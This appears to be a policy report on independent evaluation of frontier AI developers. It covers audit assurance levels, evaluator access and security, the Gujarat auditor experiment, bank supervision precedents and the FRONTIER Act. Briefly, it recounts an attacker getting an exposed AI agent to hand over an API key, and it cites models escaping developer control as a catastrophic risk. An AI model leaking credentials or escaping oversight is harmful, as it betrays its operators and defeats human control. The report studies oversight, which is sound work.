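At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The auditor might discover that a research team was using another version of the model, trained with the virology papers left in. The claim would then be true of the product but misleading about the risk, especially if the other version was poorly protected against theft. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

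An AAL-3 audit would rely on even fewer assumptions, and AAL-4 would involve continuous verification that could rule out significant deception by the company. To verify the virus claim, an AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company had not swapped in a weaker model for the test, and check again after every update. The Volkswagen diesel case shows that some companies would need this level of scrutiny. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research into how to achieve them.

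Deep access does not guarantee a high level of assurance. An evaluator with a week of white-box access to a model the company chose might provide only AAL-1 assurance. The outside tests that the Code requires before release also seem closest to AAL-1, because they cover a single model and rely heavily on information from its developer.

### Access is not evidence

In September 2026, soon after the leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, the American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article on how to make their findings useful. As the title suggests, an evaluator can have a company laptop and a desk beside the researchers and still produce nothing that supports a conclusion about safety.

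*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, suggests three questions that help to explain why: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence is there that the test supports the claim? In the virus example, the claim is about what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, but the test measures written answers. A model might score badly on the test and still be a helpful tutor, or score well and leave a novice unable to handle the equipment. Access to the model's weights would not settle what a novice could achieve, but an experiment comparing novices working with and without the model, on a harmless substitute for the virus, would come closer.

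The Code partly addresses the Brookings objection. Developers must ensure that tests are sound, that the results reflect how the model behaves outside the test and that other researchers could reproduce them. They must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. Five samples are very few, but they could reveal a badly designed question or a model that refused to answer.

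Even evaluators with precise questions may see too little to answer them, as OpenAI's pilot suggests. A company could misuse the Brookings argument to defend such narrow access by claiming that evaluators need better questions rather than more data.

### Theft and leaks

Developers' main objection to giving evaluators deeper access is that thieves could use any route they open. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this objection in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They identify seven risks, any of which could lead to someone using the model as a weapon: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended.

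The Access–Risk Matrix rates the severity of each of these risks for six types of access, from sending the model questions to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. A developer can use the ratings to match its precautions to the access it grants, instead of refusing everything beyond black-box access. The ratings are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They reflect informed judgement about what could go wrong and do not measure how often problems occur.

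The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that spring. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key that METR used to run a developer's public models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks.

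METR was slow to notice because its own experiments often use huge amounts of computing power. The developer had also donated the credits, so METR had no bill to check and could not set a spending limit on the key. The free credits therefore weakened METR's security, though such credits are usually discussed as a threat to an evaluator's independence.

The second attack, in May, was more deliberate. Someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money and perhaps access to frontier models, were targeting it. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some confidential output from sensitive models. The attackers tried this route in passing but, as far as METR could tell, did not find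 the flaw that would have let them in. An independent security researcher did find it, and METR paid the researcher a reward.

METR and its security consultants believe the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. The attacks exploited ordinary mistakes that had little to do with deep access to models, so an evaluator with only black-box access could have suffered both. But deeper access would have made the attacks more dangerous, because a stolen key to a model without safeguards could have given the attacker three weeks of help with cyberattacks or worse.

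Charnock and colleagues describe other dangers, including an evaluator who works for several developers and unintentionally passes one company's methods to another. They think developers can probably manage such risks with precautions common in other industries. An evaluator can study a model's internals through a controlled interface without being able to copy its weights. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record every file an evaluator opens, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room at the company. More advanced tools would let evaluators run tests on data they cannot see, but these are still too cumbersome and inefficient for developers to rely on at scale.

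Hurel and colleagues divide the responsibility for such measures between developers and evaluators. METR now keeps its public websites separate from its internal systems, watches for unusual use of its keys and reviews any application its researchers want to put online. It has also hired a head of security and plans to add a full-time security engineer. A smaller organisation might struggle to pay for these measures. The Code requires outside evaluators to have appropriate security, so strict standards could reduce the number that qualify. A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may release its model without one.

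## Gujarat's pollution auditors and the question of who pays

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Normally the factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran an experiment with 473 factories and changed this arrangement for about half of them. Those factories' auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less. There is little other evidence on whether outside examiners do better work when someone other than the company they examine hires and pays them.

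### How the ordinary system failed

The High Court of Gujarat created the audits because inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had failed to enforce pollution limits. Auditors visit each factory for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules look strict. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the Board can strike them off for a false report.

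*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how little these rules achieved. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and some reportedly paid as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors probably made up at least some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up.

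### What the experiment changed

The factories were in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could no longer look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund that the researchers had raised, regardless of what the auditor reported. The fee was enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.

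Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but in the first year the researchers set no penalty for inaccurate ones.

In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy, based on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average fee stayed at 45,000. A team that audited 15 factories, the most the rules allowed, would earn 262,500 rupees more in the top half than in the bottom quarter.

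### False reports and actual pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some of the factories in the ordinary system. The results for dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, show how the auditors had been misreporting. The auditors had reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did.

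A reading just below the limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors also overstated the dust at some very clean factories, perhaps because writing down a standard figure was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced this to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of factories as just below the dust limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

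In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at those that had hired them directly, which suggests that the results were not simply due to more honest auditors joining the experiment.

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They had good reasons to think those readings were genuine,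 but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a factory was more than ten times over a limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

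### Which of the reforms worked?

The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package and had too few factories to test each part separately. The bonus is a partial exception, since it began a year later. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that auditors became more honest, though something else may have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that auditors in the ordinary system reported more accurately after the colleges had recently checked their work.

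Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the work. And an auditor assigned at random for 10,000 rupees can't afford to measure anything. A government that copied only the central fund could not expect Gujarat's results. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

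### Who pays AI evaluators now

Many AI evaluators already take no fees from the companies they examine. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, but some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rule prevents a company from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again, as Gujarat's auditors did.

Donations fund almost all of METR's work. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and it earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would consider such donations if they did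 not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because evaluators should be able to earn a living like professionals in other industries. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

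Apollo used to rely more on philanthropy, including a grant of $2,178,700 described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. At the end of 2024, it was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and had raised money from investors (Apollo Research, 2026). It is also developing software to monitor AI agents, and its first target customers include companies at the frontier of agent development. Its published rules on grants and investments would not stop it from selling this software to a developer whose models it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out an evaluator with significant other business of this kind.

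Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its current pilot. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce's appeal to raise $11 million for the year, reports that about 20% of the organisation's funding was earned revenue. Transluce hoped to build this into a sustainable business, with donations subsidising work in the public interest. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, charges AI developers on principle. Its page *We are committed to transparency* explains that free work would subsidise private companies. This is a fair point, since a donor who pays to test a rich company's model covers a cost the company could easily afford.

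Accenture, which is working with Anthropic on evaluation, is a large consulting firm with many other clients, so it could survive the loss of one AI developer more easily than a small nonprofit could. But it also makes money when businesses adopt AI. Semafor's *OpenAI deepens consulting ties* (2026) reports a multiyear deal under which Accenture and three other consultancies will help persuade more businesses to use OpenAI's products. A damaging report about a leading AI model could hurt that business, even if Accenture received nothing for the evaluation.

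Taxpayers fund the state institutes. Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI's budget at £66 million a year and note that its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially fewer resources. However, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to a research fund that UK AISI had created. The grant is for independent research and is not a fee for testing OpenAI's models, but it does give the institute a reason to value its relationship with OpenAI.

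### Five ways to pay for evaluation

The party that pays an evaluator need not be the one that chooses it. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, whereas some proposals for AI would change only who pays.

| Arrangement | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays an evaluator it has chosen | The evaluator does not have to find donors | The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again |
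| Developers pay into a shared pool | No single developer controls the fee | The industry may favour undemanding evaluators, and each developer may still choose its own |
| The regulator charges a levy and assigns evaluators | The developer cannot choose or dismiss its evaluator | The evaluator has to please the regulator, which may be lenient or under political pressure |
| Philanthropists pay | The evaluator does not need the developer's money | Donors can influence priorities or withdraw their support |
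| Taxpayers pay | The evaluator needs neither donors nor the developer's money | Politicians can cut the budget, and ministers may want good relations with the industry |

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, even if their bias is unconscious. Illinois nonetheless chose this model in SB 315, whose audit requirement will apply from January 2028 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor with a strong reputation may resist the pressure better than the cheapest firm in Gujarat did, but a developer that can choose its auditor has little reason to choose the most demanding one.

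An industry pool would help evaluators that now depend on using the models for free. The pool could pay the normal price, so the evaluator would no longer owe the developer a favour. But if developers control the pool, they can jointly deny work to a critical evaluator, which may be worse than losing a single client.

A levy with assigned evaluators is the closest match to the Gujarat experiment. The levy could be small, because frontier developers have high revenues and the evaluation field is small. If the developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, which is more than UK AISI's budget. But the experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Factories that had gone to court over a cheap audit might have fought much harder against a tax to pay for a more expensive audit.

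Philanthropy has paid for much of the most critical work so far, but it is an unreliable basis for a permanent system. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring while AI companies were rapidly raising pay. Some donors may also own shares in AI companies, so an evaluator can depend indirectly on the industry's success.

Brundage and colleagues add two other possible payers: insurers, and large customers that use AI in risky or regulated work. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a direct interest in an accurate report. But an insurer whose policy covers losses of up to $1 billion pays the same for a disaster that costs $1 billion as for one that costs $100 billion, so it has less reason than the public to investigate the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these payment models yet and call for more research.

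### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the factories, and more firms wanted to join the new system than the researchers could use. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Most evaluators also specialise, for example in biological risks or deception. If only two organisations can examine a particular risk, a random draw gives the developer a 50% chance of getting the one it would have picked.

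A regulator could instead assign evaluators by expertise. A developer still could not shop for a lenient evaluator, as long as it had no say in the choice. The assignments would probably need to be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a frontier developer is much harder to understand than a textile factory.

The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. The colleges could return to the same chimney with the same type of instrument, and everyone agreed on what they were measuring. Much of AI evaluation has no such agreed measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, depended heavily on the choice of analysis, so a second evaluator could have reached a different figure without either being careless or dishonest. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could even do harm, because evaluators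 would learn to use the most conventional method and avoid reporting anything unusual.

Some parts of an evaluator's work are easier to check. A second team could rerun a benchmark on the same model version, or reread a random sample of the transcripts the first team had judged harmless. It could also arrive unannounced. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day. An AI developer that knows which records an evaluator will read has a similar opportunity. But a second team would need access to the same confidential material, which would increase the risk of leaks, and it would take up more of the time of the few qualified people.

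The problem in AI evaluation is also different. Gujarat's auditors invented readings for money. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators, and several take no fees from developers. They depend more on developers' goodwill, which they need for access to future models. A central fund would not change this, and neither does public money. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI, a government body, could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

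In Gujarat, a factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but around 30% of the factories in the experiment still submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the law applied to them. A regulator that assigned evaluators to AI developers would need a similar power to make developers give the evaluators access, and would have to use it. It would also need to act on what the evaluators found. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution when auditors reported more honestly, but they already knew the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity.

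## Examiners who work inside banks

Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. These supervisors are government examiners who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Official reviews of two banking failures suggest that examiners often notice problems early but have been much worse at getting banks to fix them.

### How on-site supervision works

A large American bank usually has more than one supervisor, and it does not choose its examiners. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, oversees the parent company through 12 regional Reserve Banks. These employ the Fed's examiners and assign a dedicated team to each large bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, is the main supervisor of national banks, and states supervise some other banks.

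The team combines formal examinations with what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. Examiners meet managers, read the bank's internal risk reports and use what they learn to decide what to examine next. In some examinations, they look at the same subject in several banks to compare them.

When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention" or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They also rate the bank's management, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and several other areas. For the largest banks, a deficient rating normally leads to an enforcement action. This may be only a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on what the bank will fix, which JD Supra describes as informal and nonpublic.

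Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). But the team that watches the bank cannot take these steps alone. For a bank with more than $100 billion in assets, a Reserve Bank needs approval from the Federal Reserve Board's staff for any enforcement action, and in practice it also seeks their agreement before changing a rating.

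### Losing sight of a risk

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which was supposed to invest the bank's spare cash conservatively, made the trades. The press nicknamed the trader behind them the "London Whale". The loss did not threaten the bank, which still earned $21.3 billion that year.

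*The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had identified risks in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office through continuous monitoring, years before the office's 2012 trading losses. The New York Fed planned examinations of the office in 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended a full one in 2009. None of these examinations took place. The financial crisis had stretched the New York Fed's staff, and its team at JPMorgan struggled to justify more people because the bank looked healthier than the others.

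The New York Fed also failed to tell the OCC why it had planned the examinations. Relations between the two agencies' teams were tense, and New York examiners said the OCC had once refused to let them join an examination of the office. The OCC concentrated on the office's main investment portfolio, which had grown to $350 billion, and paid less attention to the much smaller portfolio that later caused the losses.

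In summer 2011, the New York Fed replaced almost its entire JPMorgan team. Only two people stayed, and neither had worked on the office's governance or market risk. The net size of the derivatives portfolio grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $157 billion in early 2012. Federal Reserve staff learned from the press how significant the trades were.

The inspector general could not say whether the examinations that were never carried out would have uncovered the weak controls behind the losses. Those examinations would have taken place before the portfolio grew rapidly, so they could not have found the trades themselves. Having examiners continuously inside the bank helped the New York Fed notice the risk, but that knowledge was of little use after the people who had it moved on.

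At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, supervisors misjudged the more basic risk that depositors would rush to withdraw their money. About 94% of deposits were above the limit for government insurance, and many belonged to technology companies and their investors, who could all panic at once. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concludes that managers and supervisors seemed to assume these customers were loyal and would stay. On March 9, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed the next day.

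One of the supervisors' standard measures counted these large uninsured accounts as core deposits, which made SVB's funding look stable. Examiners who shared the managers' assumption about the customers could have missed the danger even if they had spent every day at the bank.

### Seeing a problem but not insisting

In 2009, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, hired David Beim, a former professor at Columbia Business School, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim found an "intensely deferential" culture, according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture*. He accused the New York Fed of discouraging independent thinking and of being "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks". Employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

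This type of capture can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job, because an examiner who has learned not to contradict a superior is unlikely to confront a bank's chief executive.

The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* objects that Beim treated capture as a managerial problem and neglected its causes. The foundation expects capture to spread as regulators gain power, and wants to end the Fed's regulatory role. That remedy is drastic, but the objection has some merit, because encouraging examiners to be bolder will not be enough if they have more to lose by challenging a bank than by keeping quiet.

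SVB's supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco were also reluctant to act. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, passing the $100 billion threshold for stricter supervision. The Reserve Bank therefore set up a new, larger team in 2021, which soon found serious weaknesses at SVB.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
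| 2020–2022 | Weak management of interest rate risk, in three successive annual examinations | Gave informal advice, but made no formal finding until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in how the bank managed liquidity | Issued six findings, but kept its liquidity rating in the satisfactory range |
| May 2022 | Material weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings requiring immediate attention |
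| August 2022 | Deficient governance and controls | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017, then began work on a memorandum of understanding |
| March 2023 | The bank failed | Had not delivered the memorandum or completed a downgrade for interest rate risk |

In autumn 2021, the team considered rating SVB's governance as deficient but held back, partly because its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. In the *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed an approach that was "too deliberative" and depended on consensus. Staff also described pressure from the Fed's leadership to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls such conclusions the review's most interesting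 but also its "most nebulous". The Fed acknowledged that it was hard to judge how much the change in attitude had mattered.

Keeping examiners inside a bank continuously does not remove this reluctance and may make it worse. Examiners who meet the same managers every week have a reason to stay on good terms with them. They can also always wait for one more examination before acting. Work on SVB's memorandum slowed partly because officials wondered whether upcoming examinations would give them something to add to it.

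### Insisting without effect

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. Twelve required immediate attention, and one of these, on fixing vulnerabilities in the bank's systems, had been open for 33 months.

Only one of the 31 findings concerned interest rate risk and six concerned liquidity, the two weaknesses that did most to bring the bank down. At least a dozen concerned computer systems and data. A critic of the Fed's review argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had focused on processes at the expense of material risks. The inspector general's report partly supports this. It found that examiners of large banks tended to focus on risk management processes and should have looked harder at how rising interest rates were affecting SVB's investments.

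Supervisors did make some of the right demands of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), but the bank was slow to meet them. In November 2021 they identified flaws in its plan for raising cash in an emergency. The bank had only partly fixed these when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. SVB also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage. Its managers arranged some extra funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions, which made the shortage look smaller.

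The memorandum of understanding would have put more pressure on SVB, but officials spent over seven months preparing it. Several offices at the Federal Reserve and California's state regulator had to review the text. Examiners who are continuously present at a bank can see that it has not fixed a problem, but they still need a penalty the bank wants to avoid. For example, a limit on SVB's growth would have been harder to ignore than another finding.

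### Leicht's case for a permanent presence

In a 2026 essay, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls for third-party evaluators to work inside the leading American AI companies at all times. They would read internal Slack messages, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht wants them to oversee the whole company because many of the worst risks come from decisions made before a model is finished, such as how to set up a training run. The best time to intervene may have passed before evaluators have a model to test.

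Silicon Valley Bank's managers removed protection against rising interest rates and changed the assumptions in their risk models. A supervisor who looked only at the bank's products would have missed both decisions.

Leicht prefers private evaluators to government officials, partly because the government lacks the expertise. Its agencies are also fighting over who controls AI policy, so the skills one agency builds could be wasted if another wins. Evaluators such as METR already get on well with the companies' safety staff, who might say less in a Slack channel if government officials joined it. Leicht also considers it too intrusive to put officials inside private companies.

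The evaluators would alert the government, which would then decide whether to act. They could not give a company orders themselves. Leicht doubts that Congress will legislate soon, so the essay proposes that the White House tell companies to admit evaluators, on the assumption that companies would rather agree than risk a fight. Leicht admits that this informal approach is "not precisely constitutional" and would prefer a law. A law would also last longer, since evaluators who rely on the White House could lose their access as soon as the president's attitude to a company changed.

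Leicht's answer to the danger of capture is less convincing. Leicht argues that evaluators could become more adversarial once the government required companies to admit them. But the New York Fed had legal authority over banks, and Beim still found it deferential. A legal mandate would help by removing the fear of losing access, but evaluators would still want to get on with people they see every day. The good relations that Leicht counts as an advantage could add to that pressure.

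Leicht accepts that social ties would remain a problem and that the government would have to oversee the evaluators. Government oversight may not be enough either. In 2022, the year before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve Board's staff gave the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks the top rating, "Strong".

### The powers that AI evaluators lack

The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble bank examiners in where they work more than in what they can do.

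| | Bank examiners | Evaluators inside US AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | They have legal authority to examine the bank | The company invites them and can end the arrangement |
| Choice of examiner | The regulator assigns them | The company agrees to particular evaluators |
| Response to an ignored finding | Their agency can restrict the bank, remove managers or close it | They can publish the finding, if the company's redactions allow it |
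| Who sees the findings | Mainly the bank and its regulators | The public, in part |

Hill considers the difference in powers fundamental. In Hill's view, an AI company that picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions has something like an internal compliance department. The comparison goes a little too far, because a compliance department would not have published METR's criticisms of Anthropic. But Hill is right that nothing obliges the company to act on them. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the cybersecurity company XBOW tests unreleased models, says that evaluators can make sure a company knows about a risk before it releases a model, but cannot veto the release.

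No general US law protects evaluators if a company withdraws their access after an unwelcome report. The European Commission has some of a bank regulator's powers, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under other proposals, the government would license private organisations to certify AI developers. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares one version of this idea to bank supervision. In the leading proposals, however, these organisations would compete with one another for the work, while bank examiners do not have to win a bank's business.

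AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their findings. SVB's depositors could not see the 31 findings that examiners had open against the bank. Secrecy makes some sense in banking, since news that a bank is short of cash can start a run. An AI company may have to withhold some details, but it has less reason to hide that it has ignored a warning for a year.

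Hill also warns that continuous supervision is expensive, so it can favour large companies that can absorb the cost. This matters less while only a few rich companies train frontier models, but the cost might be a serious burden for a smaller company that wanted to join them.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation limits capture by moving examiners to another company before they become too close to the first. The New York Fed replaced its JPMorgan team in 2011 as part of a general reorganisation rather than to prevent capture, but the change shows the difficulties rotation can cause. The new team had about six weeks to take over, whereas a senior OCC examiner told the inspector general that it took about 18 months to get to know JPMorgan, even after joining an established team. Leaving people in place is also risky, since the inspector general found that both the old and new teams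 depended too heavily on a few key members.

One official suggested staggering departures. If an AI company hosted six evaluators for three years each, and one left every six months, five would always remain to brief the newcomer. But if each evaluator needed 18 months to learn the company, as the OCC examiner did, half the team would still be learning at any time.

Rotation also requires enough organisations and people. Leicht regards METR as the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator, with Apollo Research some way behind. METR could move an employee from Anthropic to OpenAI, but that person would know Anthropic's secrets and might have friends at both companies.

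US law requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before they work for a bank they supervised. The JPMorgan and SVB reviews offer little evidence on whether such rules work, because they mainly blame workloads, poor planning and slow decisions, not examiners who hoped for a job at the bank. A waiting period would also do little about the deference that Beim described among people still working at the New York Fed.

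The case for making evaluators wait before they join a company they have assessed may be stronger in AI than in banking. Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team that was assessing it. But a long wait could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

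## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to audit them. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, but under this bill a company that shut out its verifier would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

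Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July. Trahan has since revised it but kept the basic design of private verifiers and a regulator in the Department of Commerce.

### Which developers the bill covers

The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three classes. Developers in all three have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

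| Class | Finances over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report regularly on the risks of internal use |
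| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire an IVO |

The framework is the company's plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

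A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would not even count as large, so it would need no outside audit. The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could not fix this because the bill only lets it raise the thresholds. It also could not lower the computing threshold, even though better training methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

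### What a verifier would examine

In the yearly audit, an auditor, who needs no licence, checks whether the developer kept to its own framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. If a company promised to test once a year whether its models could help with biological weapons, and did so, the auditor would report that it had complied, but the IVO could object that once a year was too seldom.

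The IVO would have to report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Its assessment would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, may never require an outside test of such a model.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a verifier thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss is $5 billion. The model would meet the standard if the verifier expected $10 billion in benefits. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk itself and no method for estimating the benefits. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have good reason to hire the one more optimistic about the benefits.

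### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, an organisation would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and its procedure for prescribing and checking repairs. It would also have to explain how it would keep its methods up to date with the technology. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels, and could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

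The developer would then choose a licensed IVO. For the yearly audit, the bill lets the developer pay the auditor, bans payment that depends on the results, and forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no matching rules on fees, and it leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would have to issue within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

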